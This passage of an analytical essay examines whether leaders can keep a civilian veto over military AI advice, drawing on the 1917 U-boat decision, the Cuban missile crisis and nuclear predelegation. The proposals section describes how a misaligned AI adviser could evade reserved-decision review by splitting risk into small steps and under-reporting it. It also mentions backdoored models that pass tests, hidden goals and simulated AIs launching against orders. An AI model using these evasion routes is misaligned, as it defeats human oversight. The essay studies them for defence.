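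The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Mistaken estimates of a Soviet lead helped drive this build-up, along with pressure from the Air Force, which wanted even more missiles, and Kennedy's promise of a stronger defence. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also said that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

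A "deference gap" could work in the same way and would be harder to disprove. Satellites corrected the missile estimates within about four years because launchers are large and stay in one place, but they cannot show whether a leader is willing to overrule an AI. In the ten-engagement game, believing there is a 35 percent chance that the rival defers could be enough to make a leader give up the veto. An intelligence service that was so wrong about missiles could easily produce an estimate that high. Its analysts would also expect more blame for missing a real threat than for reporting an imaginary one.

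China could just as easily hold the mistaken belief. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted an increase in PLA commentary on America's wartime use of AI that spring. In April a Chinese military commentary called it "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to embrace AI, according to a *South China Morning Post* summary that Loosley (2026) circulated. A Chinese analyst could point to a thousand targets struck in a day with Maven's help and to Hegseth's memorandum on speed. On public evidence alone, that analyst would have a stronger case that Americans defer to their AI than an American would have about China. Neither case shows that a national leader has given up the veto.

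### When the rival defers and its adviser is wrong

If a rival did defer fully, its AI could still be mistaken or misaligned. The rival's soldiers and citizens might suffer first, but a government that invades because of false readiness reports also harms the country it invades.

Bad advice could also start a war that neither government wanted. Probasco and colleagues worry that if China relies on AI to interpret world events, it may misread American diplomatic and military signals. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues warn in *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) that excessive use of AI in decisions could cause unintended clashes and leave less time for diplomacy. The RAND paper lists three routes to accidental nuclear war, one of which is the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack. Many of the dead would be in the country that Russia struck. Americans were safer in 1983 because a Soviet officer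 was willing to doubt his computer. A state therefore has an interest in its rival keeping a civilian veto, as well as in keeping its own.

This complicates the policy of keeping one's own veto and waiting for a rival's AI to ruin the rival. Suppose the rival's AI has a 5 percent chance each year of making a disastrous error, and one in five of these errors also devastates the waiting state. Over 20 years, there is a 51 percent chance that the first disaster harms only the rival, a 13 percent chance that it devastates both states, and a 36 percent chance that no disaster occurs. If keeping its veto reduces the waiting state's relative strength by 1 percent each year, it will have lost about 18 percent after 20 years.

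Waiting makes more sense if the AI is mistaken than if it is misaligned. Mistakes tend to show up in small operations before large ones, and after a few embarrassing failures the rival's leaders may start refusing advice again. A misaligned AI might give excellent advice for years, and the waiting state would come under growing pressure to copy its successful rival. It might discover the problem only when the AI acted on its own aims, and by then the AI could control a stronger military than it had at the start.

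Copying the rival would not protect the state from any of this, so it would do better to prepare for the rival's errors, for example by keeping a direct line to the rival's human leaders. If the state found a fault in the rival's AI that could start a nuclear war, telling those leaders might even be wise, although military officers would hate to give up a weakness they could exploit. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington talk to Beijing about using such systems responsibly, but they doubt that the two will reach a binding agreement.

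## Three historical tests of civilian vetoes

No leader is publicly known to have had to choose yet between an AI's war plan and their own judgment. But leaders have faced confident advice from military experts while fearing a dangerous rival. Germany's chancellor gave way to his generals and admirals in January 1917, and President Kennedy rejected his military advisers' recommendations in October 1962. American presidents also spent decades deciding how much control over nuclear weapons they could keep when the Soviet Union might strike first.

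### Germany's submarine forecast

By the end of 1916 Germany was holding off its enemies, but they had more men and resources, and Britain's blockade was causing severe hunger in German cities. The German navy wanted its submarines to sink any ship near the British Isles without warning, including neutral ones. This would probably bring the United States into the war, but the navy expected Britain to give up before the Americans could make a difference.

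Holtzendorff (1916), in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, backed this claim with a calculation. The admiral, who was chief of the naval staff, estimated that ships totalling about 10.75 million tons were supplying Britain. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. He also expected at least two-fifths of the roughly 3 million tons of neutral shipping to stay away out of fear, another 1.2 million. The combined loss would be 4.2 million tons, or 39 percent of the total. He concluded that Britain could not tolerate this and would have to ask for peace within five months. He wanted to start by 1 February, because a bad world harvest had left Britain short of grain and he thought Germany would not get another chance.

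The arithmetic is correct, but it only estimates how much shipping Britain would lose. It gives no reason to think that a country at war would surrender after losing 39 percent rather than 60. The gain was also smaller than it looked, because Holtzendorff expected the existing campaign, which spared most neutral ships, to sink 2 million tons in the same five months. Germany would therefore risk war with America for an extra 2.2 million tons, and more than half of that depended on a guess about how easily neutral shipowners would be scared off.

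Some German officials saw these problems at the time. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) collects the memoirs of several people involved and the findings of a 1920 parliamentary inquiry. One of them, Vice-Chancellor Karl Helfferich, a financial expert, spent the night of 8 January studying the navy's 37-page memorandum. He telegraphed the chancellor that nobody could say what loss of shipping would make Britain give in. He also calculated that if Americans joined the war and ate 10 percent less grain, they would free 1.7 million tons, enough to feed Britain for three months. Even if submarines sank half of it, Britain might end up with more bread than before. He argued that Germany would lose nothing by waiting a few weeks, since British stocks were already falling.

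The inquiry found that a Heidelberg professor with no great reputation in world trade had prepared the navy's analysis. He and his helpers consulted no shipping experts, and most of the people they did consult already favoured the campaign. The navy had also wrongly predicted in 1915 that a more limited campaign would make Britain give in within six weeks.

### Why the chancellor gave way

Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had stopped the same proposal in March 1916. The decision formally belonged to the Kaiser, and the chancellor could only advise him or resign. Holtzendorff had told Bethmann how many submarines were available, how many torpedoes each carried and how much shipping they should sink around Britain, about 200,000 tons a month. Bethmann compared the expected losses with the ships that Germany's enemies were building and the German merchant ships they could seize in neutral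 ports. He concluded that Germany had too few submarines, and the Kaiser agreed.

By January 1917 the navy had many more submarines, which weakened Bethmann's best argument. The politics had changed even more. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff, the most popular men in Germany, had taken over the army command in August 1916 and now supported the navy. In October the Centre Party, which held the deciding votes in parliament, had declared that the chancellor should base his decision on the army command's. On 8 January the army and navy chiefs agreed to go ahead with unrestricted submarine warfare, and to have Bethmann replaced if he refused.

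Bethmann met the Kaiser the next day for about half an hour. He said that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed or that it would fail, and then that he could not advise the Kaiser to go against his military advisers.

In his memoirs, Bethmann explains that he could have won only by offering another way to end the war on acceptable terms. He had none, because the enemy had just rejected a German peace offer and he doubted that President Woodrow Wilson could bring about a better one. So the burden of proof had moved to him. He could answer the admirals' number and date only with doubts, and most people around him believed that doing nothing meant slow defeat.

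Hindenburg and Ludendorff also said they could not answer for the war on land if the campaign started after 1 February. If it started on time, they would take responsibility for all its military consequences, including war with America. Bethmann would have been blamed for any later defeat if he had refused, but by approving he could share the blame with two generals who were national heroes. He therefore faced the incentive described in step 2, although no AI was involved.

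Bethmann and Helfferich wrote their accounts after Germany had lost, so they had reason to make the pressure sound irresistible. Most members of the 1920 inquiry thought the two men could have fought harder. The one dissenter replied that nobody had shown the civilians considered the campaign hopeless, and complained that the inquiry had never finished questioning Helfferich or the two generals.

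The decision soon became hard to reverse. On 28 January Bethmann learned that Wilson was offering to try again for peace. Bethmann was eager to respond, but the navy told him the submarines had already sailed and it couldn't recall them. The inquiry doubted this. Holtzendorff had also insisted on announcing the campaign only as it began, to leave no time for negotiation. A leader who approves a plan like this also gives up the chance to veto it later.

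### Right about the ships, wrong about Britain

For several months the submarines sank at least as much as the German navy had promised. But Britain didn't ask for peace, and the United States declared war on 6 April 1917. According to Gay, Britain ordered its merchant ships to sail in protected convoys over the Royal Navy's objections, and sinkings slowed. Holtzendorff had correctly forecast the sinkings, which he could calculate, but misjudged how Britain would respond.

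He had assumed that the enemy would keep behaving as before. The navy had made the same assumption a year earlier. According to Admiral Reinhard Scheer's memoirs on the War Times Journal site, the navy used each submarine's sinkings in 1915 as a guide to the future. Jon Lindsay raises the same problem about AI in war.

The convoy case also fits poorly with step 3, which predicts that the state whose leaders defer to their experts will gain an advantage. Germany's leaders deferred to their admirals and lost, while Britain's leaders, at least on Gay's account, overruled theirs and survived. Historians dispute how much pressure Prime Minister David Lloyd George had to put on the Admiralty, so the comparison is imperfect.

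It's harder to say whether a veto would have saved Germany. Stibbe (2009) calls the decision arguably the turning point of the war. But Germany might have lost slowly without the campaign, and the dissenting member of the inquiry noted that Britain's naval chief had feared defeat. The strongest reason to think waiting would have helped is that revolution broke out in Russia in March, two months after the decision, and soon removed one of Germany's main enemies. Ludendorff later hinted that he would have voted differently if Bethmann had held out hope of a Russian collapse. Bethmann replied that nobody could have known when it would come.

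An AI's advice might look much like Holtzendorff's, with a precise forecast, a deadline and a warning that refusal means defeat. But the AI in the argument would have a good record, and it presumably wouldn't exclude shipping experts because they might disagree. A leader might also have nobody who could check its work overnight, as Helfferich checked Holtzendorff's. The German case is no evidence for step 1, because the adviser was wrong and the sceptics had better arguments. It does support steps 2 and 4. The chancellor gave way to a forecast with obvious gaps, and a forecast without them would probably be harder to refuse.

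### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That afternoon the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, agreed that American forces should attack all significant military targets on the island and not just the missiles, according to the JFK Library. They also wanted to be ready to invade.

The Chiefs had good evidence about the targets, because spy planes had photographed the missile sites. They had much less evidence about what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would do after an attack. Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would seize West Berlin, which American troops could not defend without risking nuclear war.

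Kennedy met the Chiefs for 45 minutes on 19 October (transcript in Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001, *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*). General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, told him that the Soviets would not retaliate as long as he made clear that America would fight for Berlin. LeMay also predicted that a naval blockade, the main alternative, would lead "right into war", and compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich (History News Network). Admiral George Anderson, head of the Navy, agreed that the blockade would escalate and leave America to fight at a greater disadvantage.

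Kennedy chose the blockade. On 27 October the Chiefs again recommended bombing and then invading Cuba, and he again declined. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy had publicly promised not to invade Cuba and had secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Unlike Bethmann, Kennedy had the legal right to decide and the means to use it. He had an alternative plan, civilian advisers who had argued over it, and nearly a week to deliberate before the public knew about the missiles. He had also learned to doubt expert assurances after approving the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. LeMay's forecast contained no figures, so a president could dismiss it as one general's opinion of Khrushchev.

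### The warheads nobody had counted

The invasion would have been more dangerous than Kennedy or the Chiefs knew. American reconnaissance had found a short-range rocket launcher that could fire nuclear weapons, but nobody in Washington knew whether the warheads had arrived. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov disclosed at a 1992 conference in Havana that they had. Later research estimated that the island held roughly 100 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use against an invading force or its ships. It also held about 42,000 Soviet troops, several times the American estimate.

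Historians still argue about whether the Soviet commander in Cuba ever had permission to use these weapons without asking Moscow. During the crisis Moscow ordered him not to. He might have obeyed, but it is hard to be sure he would have with American troops landing and his communications under attack.

These discoveries make Kennedy's veto look wiser, but they can't prove it was right. If the Chiefs thought an invasion had a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war and Kennedy thought it was 20 percent, the peaceful ending would fit both estimates equally well, because nobody invaded. The warheads are a reason to raise both estimates, but by how much depends on whether the Soviet commander would have followed orders.

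If Kennedy's estimate of 20 percent was correct, taking the Chiefs' advice would still have left an 80 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. If war had been avoided, LeMay would have seemed right, and anyone who had urged caution would have seemed timid. Advice that carries a small risk of catastrophe usually works out, which is another reason a good record is weak evidence.

The blockade's success doesn't prove much either. On 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. If the captain had fired it, nuclear war might have followed, and historians might now blame Kennedy's refusal to bomb Cuba.

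Kennedy did get credit, but like Bush after the Iraq surge, he got it mainly for something the public could see, in his case the removal of the missiles. Hardly anyone knew how bad an invasion might have been until 30 years later, long after Kennedy's death.

An AI adviser working from the same photographs would have missed the warheads too. Kennedy overruled the Chiefs because he gave more weight to the worst outcome, not because he had better information. A quotation in *JFK vs. Curtis LeMay* suggests this, since he told them that the argument for a blockade was to avoid nuclear war if possible. An AI instructed to weigh that outcome as heavily might also have recommended the blockade. But if an AI with years of accurate forecasts had put the chance of Soviet retaliation at 3 percent, Kennedy would have found that estimate harder to dismiss than LeMay's assurance. The civilian advisers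 who supported him might have consulted the same AI.

### Always and never

Throughout the crisis, some American commanders had permission to use nuclear weapons if they were attacked and couldn't reach Kennedy. This permission was one response to what nuclear planners call the "always/never" problem. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. These aims conflict because a lock that stops a deranged officer can also stop a loyal one who never receives the code. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first.

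Fear of a Soviet first strike made the conflict worse. If no one but the president could order retaliation, an attack that destroyed Washington might prevent it. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore began authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. In 1956 he let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking the United States. By the end of 1959 he had approved wider instructions for the commanders of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

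Eisenhower worried about letting commanders use nuclear weapons without his approval. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) shows that he spent more than a year tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority by accident. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The authority covered only major attacks and lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. But the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany.

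In January 1961 President Kennedy's aide McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left in place the instructions that let commanders use nuclear weapons in that situation. After the Cuban missile crisis Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded that only the president should decide to use them, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

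Presidents had left some dangerous details of the nuclear plans alone for years. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes instructions still in force in 1968. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was accidental or conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a limited strike on the country responsible and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change.

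The fear behind this was partly mistaken. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a first strike was never part of Soviet military doctrine, although some Soviet officers wanted to be able to strike pre-emptively. Soviet leaders also feared an American first strike. American presidents couldn't safely have assumed any of this, and a rival may change its doctrine in a crisis. But the presidents gave up some control because of what they thought the Soviet Union might do, as leaders would under step 3.

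### Locks on the weapons

Kennedy kept predelegation but tightened control over the nuclear weapons that the United States had stationed with its NATO allies. Some were lightly guarded, and he was not sure that the arrangement was even legal. According to the National Security Archive, he stopped sending more until there were plans to fit them with locks. In June 1962, he ordered locks for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

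Engineers called these locks permissive action links. The more advanced ones were electromechanical and kept a weapon from working until someone entered the right number. The designers first called them "prescribed" action links, but switched to a name that sounded less restrictive, hoping to reassure the military.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told him that the locks would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis. He did not think they could yet keep a weapon safe from an organised group that had seized it. He added that in an emergency, headquarters could give the codes to the American officers guarding the weapons, restoring the existing level of readiness. This answered the military's main objection, but it meant the locks might offer the least protection in a crisis, when commanders would most want the codes.

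A launch lock can also be in place without giving civilians much control. The journalist Eric Schlosser, in an article excerpted in candlerblog's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’* (2014), reports that more than one source claims the Air Force set the same launch code for every Minuteman missile, which the Air Force denies. If the claim is true, officers kept the lock that civilians wanted but defeated most of its purpose, much as a leader might keep a formal veto but sign whatever the AI recommends.

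The Navy avoided such locks on its missile submarines for about 30 years. According to the Naval Submarine League, submariners argued that a lock would be redundant because a launch already required so many people. A submerged submarine is also hard to contact, so a missing code could prevent retaliation altogether. A commission reviewed the question in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and by 1997 the Navy had installed locks on all its submarine missiles, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), which draws on a BBC report. The same report says that Britain still had no such locks, and that an attempt to introduce similar ones in 1966 had met fierce opposition.

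### What decided which controls survived

Presidents gave up personal control where they thought a Soviet attack could make it unusable, since a dead president can't approve retaliation and a code may never reach a submarine. They kept control where it barely reduced readiness. A lock in West Germany added little delay, because a headquarters that can send an order to fire can usually send a code with it. Some controls also depended on a president's persistence. Eisenhower kept rewriting his instructions, and Kennedy withheld weapons until he had a plan for the locks. The Navy accepted locks only after the fear of a first strike had faded.

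This suggests that step 4 would be uneven. A state might keep its leader's veto over a blockade for decades but lose the veto over retaliation for a missile attack almost at once, perhaps in secret, as the United States did in the 1950s. The American public learned of predelegation only in the 1980s.

The nuclear case is a weaker analogy for AI advice than the other two. Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance because they might survive him, not because they had better judgment. He also knew them and trusted them to hold back, and he couldn't have known or trusted an AI in the same way. Even Perimeter, the Soviet backup system, apparently left the last step to officers in a bunker. The Soviet Union never attacked, so nobody learned whether the American commanders deserved Eisenhower's trust. A government that had delegated to an AI might also be unable to tell, after decades of peace,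 whether the AI deserved its trust.

### Human advisers and chosen cases

None of these advisers had superhuman judgment. The German navy had already made one badly mistaken forecast, and LeMay had no special record of predicting Khrushchev. Helfferich could find the flaws in Holtzendorff's reasoning in one night, and Kennedy could reasonably think his own guess about Moscow was as good as a general's. A leader who learned from these cases to distrust confident military advice might do well with an adviser like Holtzendorff but badly with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time.

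We also can't infer from these cases how often vetoes help. Historians have studied them because the stakes were enormous, and only the German forecast clearly failed. Even if all three advisers had been wrong and nobody had picked the cases for their drama, three cases would be a tiny sample, since advisers who are wrong 37 percent of the time will be wrong three times in a row about one time in 20. Other famous cases point the other way. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, and the Soviet army suffered terrible losses when it did.

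## Ways to keep a veto under competition

American presidents mostly kept control over nuclear weapons where it barely slowed the armed forces down. A veto over an AI's advice will probably also have to cause little delay to last against a dangerous rival. But such a veto is worth keeping only if it could stop a misaligned adviser and leaders would still use it under pressure. Governments and researchers have suggested several ways to preserve a veto, but none meets all three requirements well.

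### Reserving a few decisions

A government could follow its AI on nearly everything but reserve a few kinds of decisions, such as starting a war or using nuclear weapons, for humans. In the earlier example, the leader could veto anything, and the veto was worthwhile only if the one malign plan in 10,000 would do more harm than 3,750 ordinary losses.

Now let the leader veto only 2 percent of decisions, or 200 in 10,000. At the same error rates, the net loss falls from 750 plans to 15. If the malign plan is among those 200, the leader still has a one-in-five chance of stopping it, so

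harm needed = 15 ÷ 0.2 = 75 ordinary losses.

This improvement depends entirely on reserving the right 2 percent of decisions. If only half of malign advice fell within the reserved class, the harm threshold would be 150. If malign advice were no more common there than elsewhere, the threshold would return to 3,750. Errors on reserved decisions are probably worse than errors about convoys. If each did ten times as much harm, the threshold of 75 would rise to 750, still a fifth of the original.

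A misaligned AI adviser that knew which decisions were reserved for leaders could avoid triggering their review. Suppose leaders reserve any step with at least a 2 percent chance of setting off a war. Over two years the AI recommends 50 steps, each with a 1 percent chance. Together these steps carry about a 40 percent chance of war, but none of them reaches the leaders, so the veto gives no protection however much harm the war would do.

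Leaders could respond by applying their veto to accumulated risk as well as to single steps, with a review whenever the risks since the last one add up to 5 percent. That would mean ten reviews in two years, which a government could easily manage. But this requires an estimate of each step's risk. If the AI provides it and reports 0.1 percent when the true figure is 1 percent, the first review will come after the fiftieth step instead of the fifth.

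It might help to require civilian approval for steps that are hard to undo, whatever their estimated risk, because people can often tell without the AI whether a step can be reversed. German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg discovered too late that the navy would not recall its submarines. The rule could cover sending forces where they can't be recalled, or giving the AI control of another weapons system.

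Governments have done little of the work needed to draw up such a list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI's error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, officials would have to guess which 2 percent to reserve.

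Leaders would probably keep a veto over a short list of decisions that allow days of thought, because the list would affect so little of what the armed forces do. The likely exception is retaliation against a missile attack, where a president may have only minutes to decide and where Eisenhower gave up sole control.

### Setting limits before the crisis

Civilians could also control the AI earlier, by choosing its aims and limits and testing it before anyone needs its advice. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a military AI.

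Santoro gives the example of an operator who sees a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to such a van. The operator has to judge whether it is the threat from how it moves, what time it is and what is nearby. Santoro points out that if these clues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, which won't be tired or frightened. Somebody still has to weigh the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing innocent people. He thinks a government should settle this in advance, through its doctrine and rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to individual operators.

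That choice can sometimes come down to one number. If a government decides that killing the innocent occupants of a van is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the AI should recommend a strike only if

(chance that the van is hostile) × 1 > (chance that it is harmless) × 9.

A civilian could tell a targeting AI to treat striking a harmless van as 9 times as bad as sparing a hostile one. The AI would then recommend a strike only if the van was more than 90 percent likely to be hostile. By choosing this number, the civilian could influence thousands of strikes without vetoing or delaying any of them. Leaders could do the same for larger questions, such as how much risk of escalation to accept to win a battle. The number would also be easy to change. A president who had just lost a ship could cut it from 9 to 1, and the AI would then recommend striking a van that was 51 percent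 likely to be hostile.

Santoro considers the objection that combat is too varied for anyone to set the rules in advance. He replies that a situation too new for a model with extensive data is probably too new for one stressed operator as well. This is a good reply for an operator who has seconds to decide and sees only what the system sees, but it is weaker for a president, who may have several days and private information from an ally. A person who doesn't understand a situation can also wait, while a system may keep applying rules that nobody wrote for that situation.

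The 1983 false alarm is a hard case for Santoro, because Petrov prevented harm by departing from a procedure that the Soviet warning system's designers had set in advance. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI in charge of dangerous weapons could allow such disobedience. They question whether anyone should build the system if the risk is too great to allow it.

Setting aims in advance also works only if the AI adopts them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how an AI could learn a goal slightly different from the one its trainers intended, for example by favouring minor targets because they are easy to confirm. An enemy could also tamper with a model so that it passes every test but attacks allied forces when a particular signal appears. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. Control in advance is therefore an easy way to reduce mistakes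 and make political choices explicit, but it offers little protection against an AI that hides its aims.

One safeguard in Santoro's proposal might help. He wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is drifting from what they expected, instead of second-guessing individual targets. A leader's staff could watch the AI's strategic advice in the same way, and would have a better chance of noticing 50 small steps towards a war than a leader who judged each step separately.

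### A second adviser for civilians

Before overruling the AI, a leader could consult a second one, trained by a different company on different data. Suppose each is right 95 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 9.5 of every 100 questions, including 4.75 of the 5 that the first AI gets wrong. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

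This makes the veto much more useful. If the leader from the earlier example considers a veto only when the two AIs disagree, and still rejects 40 percent of mistaken plans and 10 percent of sound ones, then in every 100 plans the vetoes will stop 1.9 mistaken ones and about 0.5 sound ones. That is a net gain of about 1.4 plans, compared with a net loss of 7.5 when the leader had one adviser. The leader hasn't become any better at judging plans but now knows which ones to examine. The real gain might be smaller, since questions on which two good AIs disagree are probably hard for people too.

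Most of this benefit disappears if the advisers share a flaw. If the two AIs share 4 of their 5 mistakes, they will disagree on only 2 questions in 100, and the leader's net gain will be 0.3. When they agree, they will be right about 96 percent of the time, barely more often than one AI alone. A leader who thought the AIs' errors were independent would expect more than 99 percent.

Buying the military's AI and the civilians' AI from different companies doesn't guarantee independent advice, because both systems might rely on the same data. If two systems had used the database that listed the school in Minab as a military site, both might have recommended striking it. The civilians' AI would need some sources of its own, which would require a larger intelligence staff as well as another software contract.

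If an AI adviser is misaligned, a second AI might detect a problem in a plan that looked excellent to every human reader. This would work only if the second AI didn't share the first one's aims, which nobody can yet check reliably. Similar training might also give both systems the same hidden fault. Even so, review by a second AI is one of the few proposals that could improve a leader's chance of catching well-disguised harmful advice.

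Echevarria's objection to civilians buying their own analytics also applies here, because the supplier with the best record would become a third party to civilians' dialogue with the military. If leaders always sided with that supplier when the systems disagreed, they would in effect have only one adviser again.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some support to his worry about suppliers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recounts how the Pentagon came to treat the company as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about limits on the use of its model, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Wei and Shu warn that a supplier can affect what a state can do by building refusals into a model, changing it in an update or threatening to withdraw it. They want states to own the software that sends questions to models,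 applies the rules and keeps the records, so that they can replace any model. Owning this software would make it easier to run two advisers side by side, although it wouldn't make them independent.

A president might want a second AI adviser for selfish reasons. If a veto went badly, the president could point out that one of the AIs had supported it. But if both had recommended the plan, the president would have to explain why both were wrong, so vetoing it would be harder than with a single adviser.

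### Scoring vetoes and training people to use them

Leaders might use the veto better if they knew how good they were at it. A government could record each veto with the leader's reasons and estimated chance that the plan would have failed, then grade those estimates later. New facts would sometimes settle the question, as they did with the Chinese ship's cargo, but graders would often have to simulate the rejected plan.

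Even if every veto were graded perfectly, it would take more vetoes than most leaders ever make to tell whether a leader had any skill, so a president could leave office before anyone knew. About 17 percent of the example leader's vetoes stop a mistaken plan, compared with 5 percent for someone who vetoes at random. Over ten vetoes, the leader would stop at least one mistaken plan about 85 percent of the time, and the random vetoer would do so about 40 percent of the time.

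Exercises would solve both problems, because the organisers could run hundreds of decisions and would know which plans were flawed. They could also plant malign plans, which leaders would otherwise rarely see. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. But the organisers would have to choose the share of bad plans carefully, because a minister who trained on exercises where one plan in four was bad might veto far too often when the real figure was one in twenty.

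It might be more practical to train a leader's staff. A defence ministry could use exercises to find officials who are good at overruling software, like the small minority of bail judges whose overrides helped. Those officials could then review the AI's plans before the leader saw them.

Scoring could also discourage vetoes that protect against a misaligned adviser. In the original example, only about 1 veto in 5,750 stopped a malign plan. A leader who refused advice as insurance would get a very poor score, and the easiest way to improve it would be to refuse less often. A fair system would have to score these vetoes separately, based on whether the leader used them on suitable decisions.

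Rules about records can make refusal harder too. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum meant to speed up the approval of defences against drones. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. These rules don't concern AI advice, and they may be sensible for troops who face drone attacks. But a similar rule for vetoes would pressure leaders to approve what the AI recommends, unless approvals also needed a signed explanation.

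Somebody also has to study the records. Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed its programme for reducing civilian harm in May 2026 and found that the programme had lost staff, funding for its data platform had ended and its senior committee had stopped meeting. At the September hearing in Congress, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa said it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI reached a recommendation. A government might therefore know which plans its leaders had rejected but not why the AI had proposed them.

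### Law and system design

American rules already require human involvement in some uses of force, but they do little to protect a leader's veto over advice. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it doesn't cover software that only gives advice.

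Congress has been more specific about nuclear weapons. The 2025 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use these weapons. This statement of policy has no penalty attached and concerns how people carry out the decision, not how the president reaches it. A president who gave the order because an AI recommended it, without thinking further, would satisfy the rule.

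In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would go further. The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the Arms Control Association reports. It would also require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so an AI could still help decide what a president's nuclear options would hit.

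The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. This could help with step 2, because people would learn about some of the disasters that a refusal had prevented. But the record might be thin if nobody tests the systems thoroughly, and the office that would have to check whether they work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

None of this was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that the House had passed its own defence bill by 216 to 212, while the Senate had not taken up the committee's bill since a procedural vote failed in July. If Congress doesn't pass a compromise by 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that most of the AI language is based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

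A law might not constrain a determined president, either. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Trump administration has refused to follow some of Congress's directions in the previous defence act and denied that Congress has authority to limit its power. Congress can respond by withholding money, holding hearings or impeaching officials, but these are all slow. A president who wanted to follow the AI's advice in every case could do so without changing the law, because no law can force a leader to disagree with the AI.

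Laws can more easily require systems that make disagreement possible. Wei and Shu list four features that keep an AI's output advisory. People must be able to reject the output without stopping the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Unclear or very serious cases must go automatically to a higher level. The output must never trigger an attack by itself. Their design is conceptual, and they worry more about control by suppliers than about misalignment.

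The ban on AI triggering an attack would stop the kind of AI that launched missiles against orders in the simulations. Like the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, it would add little delay when people wanted to act, so armed forces might accept it. But it wouldn't help against an AI that persuaded the leader to order an attack.

A veto does much less damage when another plan is ready, because rejecting the first plan does not halt the work. If the backup achieves four-fifths of what a sound plan would, the 9.5 sound plans that the example leader wrongly rejects in every 100 amount to a loss of only 1.9 sound plans. The leader also stops 2 mistakes, which makes the veto slightly worthwhile even without counting malign advice. A government could get this benefit by requiring staffs to have two plans ready. The backup should come from human planners or another AI, because a misaligned adviser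 that wrote both plans could make both serve its aims.

### Promises between rivals

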